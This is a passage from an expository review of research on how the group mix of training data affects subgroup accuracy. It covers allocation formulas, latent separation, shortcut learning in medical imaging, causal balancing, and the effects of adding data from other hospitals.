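The formula would be most useful to someone who has a small dataset and must decide what to collect next. Rolf and colleagues simulated this with the book reviews. They fitted the formula to a pilot sample of 2,500 history and 2,500 fantasy reviews, then calculated the mix of the two genres that would minimise the predicted error of the worse-served group. They trained a model on a new set with that mix and compared it with models trained on a set that matched the population shares and on a 50/50 set. They repeated the procedure ten times at each of four training-set sizes.

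On average, the recommended mix gave the lowest error for the worse-served group at every size, and it did not raise the overall error. The recommendations themselves varied enormously:

| Size of new training set | Recommended share of history reviews, across ten trials | Best share in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.0002 to 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 to 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 20,000 | 0.00005 to 0.14 | 0.03 |
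| 40,000 | 0.00002 to 0.82 | 0.07 |

For a training set of 40,000 reviews, the recommended number of history reviews ranges from less than one to 32,800. This spread is partly due to extrapolation, because the fit used only samples with at least 250 reviews from the group, and the pilot never tested amounts as small as one review or 50. The range also widened as the new training set grew to eight times the size of the pilot. The average result was good partly because a wide range of mixes gives similar errors.

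In hindsight, the best training share for history was 1% to 7%, far below its 38% share of the population. This is consistent with the optimal-share rule, which minimises average error, because the aim here was to help the worse-served group. Fantasy ratings must have been harder to predict, so nearly all the data went to fantasy, which shows that the smaller group in a population does not always need more examples.

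When Alloula and colleagues used the same procedure to refit the formula to chest X-rays, the estimates were even less stable. For male patients, the estimate of σ was 278 with a standard deviation of 647, and the exponent was 2, the largest value the fit allowed. Small changes in which runs they included also changed the results. They attribute this to the fact that accuracy for male and female patients hardly depended on their shares, and many combinations of parameters can fit a flat line. In the earlier study, every group had improved to some extent as its share rose, which gave the fit more information about the curve's shape.

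Learning curves may not follow a power law at all. *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a database of learning curves for a range of machine-learning methods, contains more curves in which error does not fall smoothly and steadily, as expected, than an earlier version had suggested. A formula in which error can only fall with more data will miss any stretch where error rises, and fitting it to that stretch will give misleading predictions for larger sample sizes.

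Alloula and colleagues instead fitted a straight line to each group's accuracy against its share of the training data. As the share rose from 0% to 100%, accuracy rose by about 0.4 percentage points when groups were defined by the patient's sex and 3.4 points when they were defined by the angle of the X-ray. The line is much more stable than the power law, and it shows that balancing the angle deserves more effort than balancing the sexes. But it can't be used to choose the best mix, because if every group's error is a straight line in the share, so is the overall error, and its lowest point is always at 0% or 100%. Alloula and colleagues also found that the true curves were about twice as steep near those ends. They caution against precise targets such as 35% women and 65% men, because confounding factors, noise and differences in how informative each example is would make them unreliable.

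In practice, the formula is better at ruling out bad mixes than at picking the best one. The overall-error curves are flat in the middle, so a developer can miss the ideal share by a wide margin with little increase in average error, while leaving a group almost entirely out can increase error substantially. Rolf and colleagues suggest treating a recommended share as one signal among many, and being more cautious when the new dataset will be much larger than the pilot or come from a different population. A developer can also repeat the fit on random subsets of the pilot sample. If the recommended share jumps from near zero to 80%, as it did for the book reviews, the pilot is too small to set a target.

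## Why some groups gain from a larger share and others do not

In some experiments a group's accuracy rose steeply with its share of the training data, and in others it did not change. A developer can measure the effect by training many models on different mixes of data, as Rolf and colleagues did to fit their formula, but that is expensive. Alloula, Jones and colleagues looked for a property that would predict the difference in advance. They describe this work in *Representation Invariance and Allocation* (2025), the revised version of their study of chest X-rays, skin lesions and other data.

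### Slopes at eleven shares

Alloula and colleagues first trained a model on a random sample of a dataset, then fine-tuned it, which means they continued its training on a second set of examples. They kept the second set the same size and varied one group's share of it from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They fine-tuned nine models at each share and fitted a straight line to each group's balanced accuracy.

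The four tasks were to tell odd from even handwritten digits, find fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, tell malignant from benign skin lesions, and recognise toxic online comments. For each of the last three, the researchers divided the data into groups in several ways, such as by sex, age or type of scanner. They also included a random split, whose slope should be zero. The table shows some of the slopes. Each slope is the change in accuracy when a group's share rises from 0% to 100%. The last column is for models in which only the final layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into an answer, could change in the second stage.

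| Task | How the data were divided | Whole model fine-tuned (points) | Final layer only (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Angle of the X-ray | 3.4 | 0.1 |
| Chest X-rays | Portable or fixed scanner | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Chest X-rays | Age | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Chest X-rays | Sex | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Chest X-rays | Race | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Skin lesions | Data source | 12.9 | 2.0 |
| Skin lesions | Sex | 5.8 | 0.4 |
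| Skin lesions | Random split | −1.0 | −0.1 |
| Comments | Mentions sexual orientation or not | 9.4 | 0.0 |
| Comments | Mentions race or not | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Comments | Random split | 0.8 | −0.1 |

Results for the random splits varied by up to a point, so slopes of that size in the skin-lesion and comment data could be noise. The same trait can matter in one task and not in another. For example, sex made a difference of 5.8 points for skin lesions but 0.4 for chest X-rays. One reason may be the amount of data, since the second stage used 3,184 skin images and 22,353 X-rays. When Alloula and colleagues repeated the X-ray experiment with fewer images, the slopes were slightly steeper.

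A share of 0% here applies only to the second stage of training. The random sample in the first stage contained patients of all ages, so the model that did as well for older patients without seeing any in the second stage had already learned from some in the first. The slopes were larger when the researchers trained models from scratch in a single stage.

### Three common explanations

Alloula and colleagues found that three properties of a group did not reliably predict, across datasets, how steeply its loss fell as its share of the training data rose. These were scarcity in earlier training, lower initial accuracy, and very uneven numbers of positive and negative cases. Researchers often assume that a group with any of these properties will gain most from extra data.

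For skin lesions, the correlations with the gain were all close to zero (−0.10, 0.06 and 0.03). For chest X-rays, only low starting accuracy was related to the gain, with a correlation of 0.52. In the comment data, low starting accuracy had a correlation of 0.93 and class imbalance had an absolute correlation of 0.95, while scarcity just missed statistical significance. These explanations are therefore unreliable, though they may sometimes be right. The comment data also cannot separate them from one another. For example, comments that mention sexual orientation are both scarce (3% of the data) and more often toxic than the rest (26% compared with 11%).

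### Latent separation

Alloula and colleagues propose that whether a group gains from a larger share of the training data depends on how the model represents the groups internally. A neural network converts each input into a list of numbers, called its representation, and the final layer computes the answer from that list. In their chest X-ray model, the list has 1,024 numbers. Latent separation is the distance between two groups' representations among examples with the same correct answer. If the lists for sick men resemble those for sick women, and those for healthy men resemble those for healthy women, the final layer learns much the same thing from an X-ray of a man as from an X-ray of a woman, so replacing one with the other should change little.

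In the digit task, Alloula and colleagues coloured half of the digits red and half green. A model that sorts odd from even numbers has to represent something about which digit it sees, because 7 and 9 are both odd but look different, but it does not need the colour. The researchers then varied the share of red digits in one experiment and the share of digits below 5 in another. Accuracy on red and green digits hardly depended on their shares, but accuracy on low or high digits fell sharply when there were few of them in the second stage.

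The internal distances matched this pattern. The separation between low and high digits was 0.17, about twice the separation between red and green digits, which was close to that between random groups. Both divisions split the data in half, with the same proportion of odd digits and the same starting accuracy on each side, so none of the three common explanations would have predicted a difference.

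Latent separation differs from how easily a classifier can identify a group, which *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification* (2023) had earlier linked to bias in medical models. Jones and Glocker trained a classifier that could tell a patient's sex almost perfectly from a chest X-ray, yet the sex mix of the training data barely affected diagnostic accuracy on X-rays from the same collection. A model can learn to find fluid in the lungs without using most of the features that distinguish men's X-rays from women's.

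#### The theorem

Alloula and colleagues measure separation by total variation distance, which compares two distributions. If each sorts examples into the same set of bins b, then

TV(P, Q) = ½ × sum over bins of |P(b) − Q(b)|

The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. For example, if 70% of one group and 50% of another fall in the first of two bins, the distance is ½ × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2. If the two groups are equally likely, someone who sees only an example's bin can guess its group correctly at most 60% of the time.

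The theorem is about two models that share a fixed representation and differ only in the final layer, because the researchers trained that layer on different mixes of groups. Suppose that among test examples with the same correct answer, the two groups' representations are at most ε apart. Then for either group a,

|Acc′(a) − Acc″(a)| ≤ 2ε + |Acc′ − Acc″|

Acc′(a) and Acc″(a) are the two models' balanced accuracies for the group, and Acc′ and Acc″ are their balanced accuracies for everyone. Adjusting the mix can change a group's accuracy by at most twice the separation ε, plus any change in overall accuracy. If ε is 0.05 and overall accuracy changes by 0.2 points, the group's accuracy can change by at most 10.2 points.

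The proof relies on the final layer dividing all possible representations into a "yes" region and a "no" region. A group's accuracy on its positive cases is the fraction of them whose representations fall in the "yes" region. Because the groups are at most ε apart, this fraction is within ε of the fraction for all positive cases, and the same holds for negative cases. Each of the two models contributes up to ε, which gives the 2ε in the bound. The rest of the bound is the difference between the two models' accuracy on all groups combined.

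An intermediate step of the proof gives a tighter limit for large groups. A group that makes up a fraction π of the examples with a given answer is within (1 − π)ε of everyone. For a group that supplies 90% of the test examples, the 2ε limit shrinks to 0.2ε, but for the 10% minority, usually the group of most concern, it is still 1.8ε.

The theorem guarantees that the mix matters little when separation is low, but not that it matters a lot when separation is high. Its limit is also loose. The separation between red and green digits was about 0.085, for which the theorem allows a change of 17 points, but the measured change was close to zero.

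ε is also hard to estimate. Alloula and colleagues computed the distance for each number in the representation separately and averaged the results. Two groups can look alike on every number and still differ in how the numbers combine, so the true distance may be larger than the average. Small samples inflate the estimate. The skin-lesion test set had only 1,000 images, and even random groups appeared to be more than 0.25 apart, which makes the limit useless there.

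### Tests of the idea

The theorem gives only an upper limit, so experiments are needed to test whether separation predicts the actual slopes. Alloula and colleagues found a significant correlation between separation and slope in the chest X-ray, skin-lesion and comment data when they trained only the final layer. They got similar results with two other measures of distance.

The correlation also held when the researchers fine-tuned the whole model or trained from scratch, where the theorem's assumption of a fixed representation fails. It ranged from 0.33 to 0.93, and the loss slopes were up to ten times as steep. Separation barely changed with the mix in these experiments, which the researchers attribute to real differences in the features the groups require. For example, signs of disease look different in X-rays taken from the front and from the side, so a model needs to represent the two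 views differently whatever the mix.

These correlations rest on few points, one for each way of dividing the data into groups. There were only five for the skin-lesion data and six for the comment data, and with five points a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant. Alloula and colleagues also did not test whether separation predicts the gain better than class imbalance does in the comment data, where both correlations were strong.

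A more practical test used two general-purpose radiology models, each trained on over a million images. CheXagent learned from images and text, and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2 from images alone. Before any further training, the researchers measured how far apart the groups were in each model. Groups defined by how the X-ray was taken were furthest apart, followed by age, ethnicity and sex. The researchers then trained a new final layer on 16,000 X-rays with varying mixes of groups. Balancing the data by imaging view or procedure raised accuracy by two to three points, while balancing by sex or race had hardly any effect. The correlations between separation and slope ranged from 0.60 to 0.95. The X-rays came from the same collection as in the earlier experiments, so the result shows that the idea holds for other models but does not test it at other hospitals.

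The researchers also tried to reduce separation directly by penalizing the model for placing the two imaging views far apart during the first stage of training on chest X-rays. They measured the effect on five divisions of the data with high separation.

| | Ordinary training | Training with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average separation | 0.995 | 0.87 |
| Change in group accuracy from 0% to 100% share | 1.0 point | 0.0 points |
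| Overall accuracy | 79.4% | 73.7% |

Sensitivity to the mix disappeared, as the idea predicts. But the penalty removed a sensitivity of one point and lowered overall accuracy by 5.7 points. A model that has lost useful information may respond less to any change in its training data, so the test is only modest evidence that separation is the cause. The theorem does not help explain the result either, because at a separation of 0.87 it allows any change in accuracy.

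The loss of accuracy is consistent with a result by Jones and Glocker on methods that remove group information from representations. They prove that if the training and test data have the same distribution, removing information that an ordinary model would have used must discard something relevant to the answer. The removal can help only if the link between group and answer is expected to change once the model is in use. Developers who want a model to be insensitive to the mix of groups in its training data therefore have reason not to remove group information from its representations.

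### Unequal difficulty

Another explanation is that the task is harder for some groups, which therefore need more examples. Claucich, Hooker and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness of Deep Ensembles*, tested this on artificial data for two groups, which they called men and women. They made the task harder for women by flipping up to 50% of the women's training labels at random. With no flipped labels, a 50/50 mix minimised the gap between the groups. As the proportion of flipped labels rose, the mix that minimised the gap contained more women. This mix also gave the highest overall accuracy.

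They then varied the sex mix in two real tasks, with equal numbers of positive and negative cases for each sex. They called a task harder for whichever sex had lower accuracy after training on a 50/50 mix. Lung opacity was slightly harder to find in women's chest X-rays, and the best mix was 60% women. Blond hair was harder to recognise in photographs of male celebrities, and the best mix was 80% men. Compared with 50/50, the 80% male mix narrowed the accuracy gap by 3.4 points and raised overall accuracy by 0.45%. The researchers found these mixes by comparing results across several, so part of such a small overall gain could be luck.

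This agrees with the optimal-share rule of Rolf and colleagues, which gives a group a larger share if its error starts higher and falls with more of its own data. But lower accuracy at a 50/50 split does not show that a group's error will fall with more data. Chen and colleagues showed that more examples do not reduce the error if the inputs contain too little information about the group. More data does help when labels are flipped at random.

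Alloula and colleagues found that low starting accuracy was related to the gain from a larger share of the training data for chest X-rays and comments, but not for skin lesions. Low starting accuracy is close to what Claucich and colleagues call difficulty. Claucich and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may depend on the model, and that a group may do worse at 50/50 because its training examples are less varied. They suggest measuring difficulty by how often experts get a case wrong.

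### Shortcuts and unequal disease rates

A group may also do worse because the model relies on a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but is not a sign of what the model should detect. For example, doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube called a chest drain. A model can learn to look for the drain, which helps it recognise patients who have already been treated but not those who still need a diagnosis.

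Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, found that this shortcut explains much of the gap between men and women that had puzzled earlier researchers. They trained models on X-rays from equal numbers of men and women and found that the models gave higher scores to images with a drain, whether or not the lung had collapsed. Drains were not equally common in the two sexes:

| X-ray collection | Patients | Men with a drain | Women with a drain |
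|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | With a collapsed lung | 49.5% | 42.8% |
| CheXpert | With a collapsed lung | 50.5% | 50.2% |
| CheXpert | Without a collapsed lung | 23.0% | 14.7% |

These figures can explain the reversal Weng and colleagues found, in which models did better for men in the NIH images and for women in CheXpert. In the NIH images, a drain was more common among men with a collapsed lung than among women with one, which made the men's condition easier to detect. In CheXpert, among patients without a collapsed lung, more of the men than the women had a drain, which would cause false alarms for men.

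When Olesen and colleagues tested the models on a set of CheXpert patients in which drains were equally common in both sexes, the difference in AUC was no longer statistically significant. Only 972 CheXpert images had drain labels, so a smaller gap could remain. Adding more X-rays of either sex would not reduce a gap caused by drains, which calls for training data where drains do not predict the diagnosis.

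A model can learn to use sex as a clue to disease if the disease is more common in one sex in its training data. *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models for photoacoustic tomography* (Knopp, Bender and colleagues, 2025) studied calf scans that help to diagnose narrowed leg arteries. Every training set had 48 people, half of them women and half of them sick, and only the number of men among the sick varied, from 12 to 24. When all the sick people were men and all the healthy people were women, the model's AUC was 0.21 lower on a test set with equal disease rates in men and women than on one with the same pattern as the training data. Each test set had only 24 people, so the size of the drop is uncertain. But it occurred with equal numbers of men and women in the training data, which shows that equal numbers alone do not prevent a model from using sex as a clue.

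Wrong labels do more damage when a model can identify the group, as Jones and Glocker found for medical images. Ceccon and colleagues found the same in a mix of tabular data and medical images. They measured how well a classifier could infer a person's group from the other inputs. In the four comparisons where its AUC was above 0.9, changing all of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative widened the gap in true positive rates to between 0.48 and 0.67. In the two where it was below 0.7, the gap did not change significantly. A larger share of badly labelled data can therefore make a model worse for a group it can identify.

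### Causal accounts of when balancing fails

Balancing the numbers in each group does not remove a link between group and answer, so some developers balance the two jointly. They give each example the weight

weight = P(answer) × P(group) ÷ P(answer and group)

For example, in a dataset where 30% of patients are sick and 20% are women, 6% would be sick women if sex and disease were unrelated. If only 3% are sick women, each of them counts double. In *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) used a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which, to work out when this weighting succeeds.

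They tested it on handwritten digits, which a model had to classify as smaller or larger than 5. A band of red or blue noise at the top of each image marked its group, and the colour usually corresponded to the correct answer. The table gives accuracy on test images where colour and answer were unrelated. Worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on the group where it is lowest.

| Training data | Accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
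|---|---|---|
| Colour linked to the answer | 71.7% | 38.0% |
| Jointly balanced | 88.0% | 83.6% |
| Jointly balanced, with a second mark also linked to the answer | 64.7% | 55.5% |
| Jointly balanced, with a colour that depends on both group and answer | 67.2% | 0.0% |

Balancing worked when colour was the only misleading clue. It failed in the third row because the researchers had balanced for colour but not for the position of a green cross, which also predicted the answer. In the fourth row, one colour appeared only when the group and the answer each had a particular value, so colour still helped predict the answer after balancing.

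Schrouff and colleagues prove that joint balancing is enough if two conditions hold. First, the features that the group does not influence must contain all the information in the balanced data that helps predict the answer. Second, among examples with the same answer, those features must have the same distribution in both groups. The second condition means that the latent separation is zero for the features the model should use.

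The conditions usually hold when the answer causes the input, as a disease causes a shadow on an X-ray, and the answer's link with the group is accidental. They often fail when the input causes the answer. Schrouff and colleagues predicted whether readers found Amazon reviews helpful from the reviews' text, after adding artificial word endings that marked two groups. Joint balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 9.2% to 39.9%, but the model was less accurate than one trained on the original data with a penalty for letting its predictions depend on the group. Combining the penalty with balancing gave worse results, because balancing had created a new dependence between the group and the useful parts of the text.

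They also studied blond hair in the same celebrity photographs that Claucich and colleagues used. About half of the women and 7% of the men are blond. Joint balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 31.4% to 67.4%, still well below the overall accuracy of 83.9%. Further tests suggested that some other factor was linked to both hair colour and sex. The task that Claucich and colleagues describe as harder for men may therefore seem harder partly because a hidden clue works less well for them, though neither study settles this.

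Latent separation predicts whether changing a group's share of the training data will change accuracy. Difficulty concerns which group needs more data, while shortcuts and causal graphs help explain why a gap remains after balancing. Developers can compute latent separation from an existing model and a labelled sample, but they often lack the knowledge needed to draw a causal graph.

### Limits of the evidence on separation

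Alloula and colleagues tested only yes-or-no tasks and divided people into only two groups at a time. Accuracy that does not depend on the mix of White and non-White patients could still depend on the mix of ethnic groups within "non-White". The choice of groups also affects how well remedies work. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula et al. found that correcting for some sets of groups gave worse results than doing nothing, and that the best way to help one set of groups was sometimes to correct for a different set.

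The effects were often small, particularly when only the final layer could change. The experiments also kept the total amount of data fixed, so they do not show how much a group would gain if a developer added examples without removing others. Separation also does not indicate the best mix of training data.

Alloula and colleagues warn that people could misuse the finding to justify not investing in data for marginalised groups. They recommend reporting the uncertainty of the estimates, checking the conclusion in several experiments and asking experts in the field whether it makes sense. A developer also needs labelled examples from a group to measure its separation, and the estimate is least reliable for groups with the fewest examples.

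## Experiments that add data from new sources

Many developers have already used all the records they own and must decide whether to add records from another source, such as another hospital. Experiments that only change a group's share within one pool of data don't address this decision. The added records reduce the error that comes from having few examples, but they also change the mix, because the other hospital admits different patients and orders different tests. The harm from the new mix can outweigh the benefit of the extra data. Rolf and colleagues' skin-lesion model, for example, improved when they left out the largest study.

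### Distance from the target population

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 records at a distance of 0.1 from the patients its model will serve, and adds 4,000 records from another hospital, at a distance of 0.4 from those patients. Distance here can be total variation distance, which runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The new records make up 80% of the combined training set, which is therefore at a distance of at most 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.34. The training set is now five times as large and up to 3.4 times as far from those patients.

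The limit follows from a property called convexity, which total variation shares with a family of similar measures known as f-divergences:

distance(mixture, target) ≤ sum over sources of (source's share × distance(source, target))

The true distance can be smaller, because differences from the target in opposite directions partly cancel out. For example, suppose half of the target patients are over 65, and the hospitals differ from the target only in age. At the first hospital, 60% of the 1,000 patients are over 65.

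| Records added | Over 65 in the added records | Over 65 in the combined set | Distance from the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 60% | 0.10 |
| 4,000 | 90% | 84% | 0.34 |
| 4,000 | 10% | 20% | 0.30 |
| 250 | 10% | 50% | 0 |

A small amount of data from a distant source can therefore correct a bias that a large amount would replace with a worse one.

In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) used convexity to work out when adding a source must increase the distance between the training data and the target population. The distance must increase if the new source is farther from the target than the combined set is, by a margin that grows with how much the sources' differences from the target cancel out. A greater distance raises the upper limit on the model's error for the target, but the actual error may still fall because the training set is larger.

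They also showed the trade-off with US census data. They trained models to predict income in South Dakota, first on 4,000 local records and then with 12,000 Californian records added. The added records lowered accuracy for South Dakotans by 2.5 to 3.5 points in four of five types of model, and accuracy for the worst-served racial group fell by similar amounts. On a test set drawn from all the available sources, however, accuracy kept rising. Geography was not a good guide to which state to add, since records from Louisiana helped as much as a mixture from states near South Dakota.

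### Intensive-care records from twelve hospitals

The main experiments by Shen and colleagues used eICU, a public database of intensive-care stays at 208 US hospitals. They took the twelve hospitals with more than 2,000 stays each and trained models to predict which patients would die. The models were a logistic regression, a set of decision trees and a small LSTM, a neural network that reads measurements in sequence. Each hospital supplied 1,500 training records and 400 test records.

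Adding one hospital's records to another's had unpredictable effects. For the logistic regression, data from hospital 443 raised the AUC at hospital 243 by 0.08 and lowered it at hospital 420 by 0.01. Shen and colleagues therefore looked for a simple way to choose a source. They trained a simple classifier to tell two hospitals' records apart and averaged its confidence. A score near 0.5 means the records are hard to distinguish, and one near 1 means they are very different. Scores from 50 records were almost the same as scores from 2,000, so a hospital could ask for a small sample before negotiating for the rest.

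The score had a statistically significant correlation of −0.30 with the change in AUC when a model trained at one hospital was tested at another, but it accounted for only about 9% of the variation. Differences in the age, sex and racial make-up of the hospitals' patients had no significant correlation with that change. At hospital 199, adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised the AUC from 0.842 to 0.855, adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826, and adding a mixture of data from all the hospitals left it unchanged.

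The heuristic was much less reliable for the worst-served racial group. Adding the three most similar hospitals raised that group's accuracy from 0.583 to 0.833 at hospital 443 but lowered it from 0.750 to 0.500 at hospital 199. However, 96% of the patients at hospital 199 were White, so a test set of 400 would contain about seven Black patients, and the drop could come from changed predictions for two of them.

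#### The 2026 follow-up

Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, focused on accuracy by ethnic group. They used the same twelve hospitals and the same three types of model. For each hospital, they trained a model on 1,000 of its records, then added 1,000 from one other hospital and measured the change on 400 local patients. As a control, they instead added 1,000 more records from the same hospital. In a separate experiment, they added only the patients of one ethnic group from the other hospital.

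Adding data often raised overall accuracy while lowering a smaller group's accuracy. At hospital 458, every added source improved the logistic regression's accuracy overall and for White and Black patients, but nearly every one lowered it for patients recorded as "Other". At hospital 167, every source raised the overall AUC and lowered it for Black patients. More records from the same hospital usually helped, but typically less than the best outside source. Some of that difference is probably luck, because the best of eleven outside sources, picked by its test result, will tend to look better than the single same-hospital control.

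Small numbers also weaken the evidence of harm. "Other" patients made up 5% of patients at hospital 458, or about 21 in a test set of 400. Tan and colleagues measured every change against the same starting model. If that model happened to do well on those 21 people, every addition would look harmful.

They then tested three rules for choosing a source to help a particular group:

- Choose the source in which the group makes up the largest proportion.
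- Choose the source with the most patients from the group.
- Choose the source whose patients from that group are most similar to the target hospital's, using the earlier similarity score.

None of the rules reliably predicted the gain. With logistic regression and decision trees, Tan and colleagues found no significant relationship for any group. With the LSTM, all three rules predicted the gain for Black patients but for no other group. Those three results overlap because hospitals with a high proportion of Black patients also tend to have a large number of Black patients.

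The result for similarity is weak because Tan and colleagues tested for a correlation separately at each target hospital, with only about a dozen sources to compare. With a sample that small, a correlation has to exceed roughly 0.6 to be significant, so the tests would usually miss a true correlation of 0.3, the size Shen and colleagues had found. The experiments show that a developer cannot rely on these rules with this much data, but similarity could still matter.

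### Mean discrepancy and calibration

Hospitals also differ in how often the outcome occurs. In the study by Shen and colleagues, 1.9% of patients at hospital 73 died, compared with 5% to 10% at the others. A model that trains on many records from a hospital with few deaths will tend to predict too few deaths elsewhere. Tan and colleagues measure this kind of error for a group with the mean discrepancy:

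mean discrepancy = | proportion of the group predicted to have the outcome − proportion who have it |

Suppose 10 of the 100 patients in a group die, and the model misses eight of the deaths and raises two false alarms. It predicts four deaths instead of ten, so the discrepancy is 0.06, while the error rate is 0.10. Misses and false alarms cancel out in the discrepancy but add up in the error rate, so the discrepancy can't exceed the error rate. If the discrepancy is 0.06, accuracy is at most 94%. A low discrepancy doesn't guarantee high accuracy, however. A model that predicted ten deaths but chose the wrong ten patients would have a discrepancy of zero and an accuracy of 80%.

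In all the minority groups, sources that reduced the discrepancy tended to raise accuracy. Tan and colleagues propose choosing the source that reduces it most for the group a developer wants to help. But measuring the discrepancy requires training a model with each candidate source and testing it on labelled patients from the group, and a developer who has done that can compare accuracy directly. The correlation is also partly arithmetic, because discrepancy and accuracy depend on the same mistakes. If a model hardly ever raises a false alarm, the two are nearly the same number.

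The discrepancy is more useful as a diagnosis, because a developer can correct a wrong overall rate without new data. Calibration adjusts a model's predicted probabilities to match observed rates, so that about 20% of the patients given a 20% risk have the outcome. Tan and colleagues set aside 200 records with the same mix of hospitals as the training set. They used isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never decreases from the model's scores to the observed rates. The table gives the average change in each group's accuracy, in percentage points, for the best, median and worst of the available sources.

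| Added source | Black, uncalibrated | Black, calibrated | Other, uncalibrated | Other, calibrated | White, uncalibrated | White, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | +4.2 | +3.4 | +6.1 | +8.7 | +2.3 | +2.8 |
| Median | +0.6 | +1.5 | +1.2 | +0.1 | +0.7 | +2.2 |
| Worst | −4.1 | −5.9 | −3.4 | −13.0 | −3.4 | +1.2 |

Tan and colleagues conclude that a well-chosen source combined with calibration generally works best. The results for White patients support this, since calibration improved all three rows and removed the loss from a bad source. For "Other" patients, calibration produced both the largest gain and the largest loss in the table. For Black patients, it lowered the best result and made the worst one worse, although the worst-case difference is smaller than the uncertainty of about four points.

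The calibration sample may explain why White patients benefited most. At a hospital where 5% of patients are Black, a sample of 200 records would include about ten Black patients, so the adjustment would mostly fit everyone else. The study also found that the best source without calibration nearly always beat the worst source with it, and concluded that choosing data matters more than calibrating. That comparison favours data selection, because a developer does not know in advance which source will be best.

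### Hospital shortcuts

Differences in disease rates can do more damage when a model can recognise which hospital a record came from. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained models on one of four public chest X-ray collections, then trained them again with a second collection added. They tested both versions on patients from both hospitals for each of nine labels, making 108 comparisons. In each comparison, they split the test images into four groups, by hospital and by whether the label applied, and recorded the lowest group accuracy.

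Adding the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of the 108 comparisons, or 43%, even though half of the test concerned that hospital. With the total number of images held fixed, the share rose to 51%, so some of the benefit in the other cases had come simply from having more images.

Compton and colleagues' explanation is a shortcut that neither collection contains by itself. About 6.8% of the images in one collection showed pneumonia, compared with 1.3% in another. Once a developer combines the two, knowing the hospital helps to predict pneumonia, although it doesn't help to tell sick from healthy patients within either hospital. The networks could have used this clue, since a simple classifier could identify the hospital almost perfectly from the internal representations of models trained only to detect disease, even for hospitals absent from the training data. Given a patch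 of 8 by 8 pixels, a network trained to identify the hospital chose correctly among the four 73% of the time.

A model that uses the hospital as a shortcut is right about sick patients at the hospital with more disease and healthy patients at the other. In 37 of the 47 harmful cases, accuracy rose for these patients and fell for the rest, as expected if the model had learned this shortcut. The overall disease rate probably mattered as well. The median worst-group accuracy for pneumonia was only 0.16, and for most diseases the harm was greater when the added collection had a lower disease rate than the original. Adding many healthy patients can make a model miss more sick patients at both hospitals, whether or not it recognises the hospital.

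Compton and colleagues tried to remove the shortcut by discarding healthy images from the hospital with less disease until the two hospitals' disease rates matched. In the 47 cases where adding the second hospital had hurt, balancing gave better worst-group accuracy than the unbalanced mixture in 45, but it beat training on a single hospital in only 33. In the 61 cases where adding the second hospital had helped, balancing made results worse in 26, probably because it discarded so much data. For example, raising the pneumonia rate from 1.3% to 6.8% would require a developer to discard about four-fifths of the collection.

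### Larger pools and better ways to combine them

The intensive-care experiments started each hospital with only 1,000 or 1,500 of its own records before adding outside data, and outside data can help most when a hospital has so few. Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026), in *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, used 122,251 intensive-care stays from three US health systems. Their best model had an average AUC of 0.810 when trained on each system's own data and 0.816 when trained on data from all three. Models trained on one system's records matched the shared models after roughly 3,000 examples. Burkhart and colleagues suggest that records from elsewhere may be redundant or conflict with local practice.

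Pooling also changed the racial mix. Black patients accounted for 55% of stays at the University of Chicago, 12% and 7% at the other two systems, and 18% in the combined data. The average AUC at Chicago rose by 0.004, but that average covers all patients, so it does not show whether AUC improved for Black patients.

The effect of pooling depends on how a developer represents the records. Hur, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-lingual Multi-institutional Electronic Health Record based Predictive Model*, combined seven datasets from the United States, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Austria. One method used 48 variables that researchers had matched by hand across hospitals, and pooling lowered its average AUC from 0.780 to 0.774. Another turned each record into text and translated the Dutch and German words into English, and pooling raised its average from 0.776 to 0.788. For each method,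 AUC changed in the same direction at all seven sites, so part of the harm from adding a source may come from failing to put its records into a common form.

A little local data can also help a developer judge how far to rely on data from other sites. In simulations, *A Multisite Super Learner for Survival Prediction with Limited Target-Site Data* (2026) found that a method that allowed for differences between sites beat simple pooling when those differences were moderate or large and the method had a small sample from the target site. Without that sample, it did no better than pooling.

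### From hospitals to the web

Average accuracy can hide a small group's losses at any scale, but the intensive-care results do not show how often this happens in models trained on billions of web pages or images. The hospital experiments used small models, and adding 1,000 records doubled the training set. A very large model can learn separate rules for sources it recognises, and it has many examples from the common sources. A model that predicts the next word also has no single outcome whose rate differs between sources, as the death rate does between hospitals. The closest parallel to the hospital results is probably the interference between languages in a model of fixed size.

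*Scaling Laws Do Not Scale* (Diaz and Madaio, 2023) argues more broadly against assuming that more data helps everyone. Scaling laws are formulas that predict how a model improves as its data and size grow, usually on one measure averaged over one test set. Diaz and Madaio argue that the score depends on who is in the test data. They add that larger datasets include more communities, which can disagree about what a good answer is, as annotators from different backgrounds disagree about what counts as hate speech. They conclude that the risk of one measure misrepresenting some of these communities grows with the data.

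This differs from an accuracy gap, in which everyone agrees on the right answer but the model gives it to some groups less often. The argument is conceptual. It explains why a rising average is poor evidence about a community whose idea of quality the test leaves out, but it does not establish that any group's accuracy falls as data are added.

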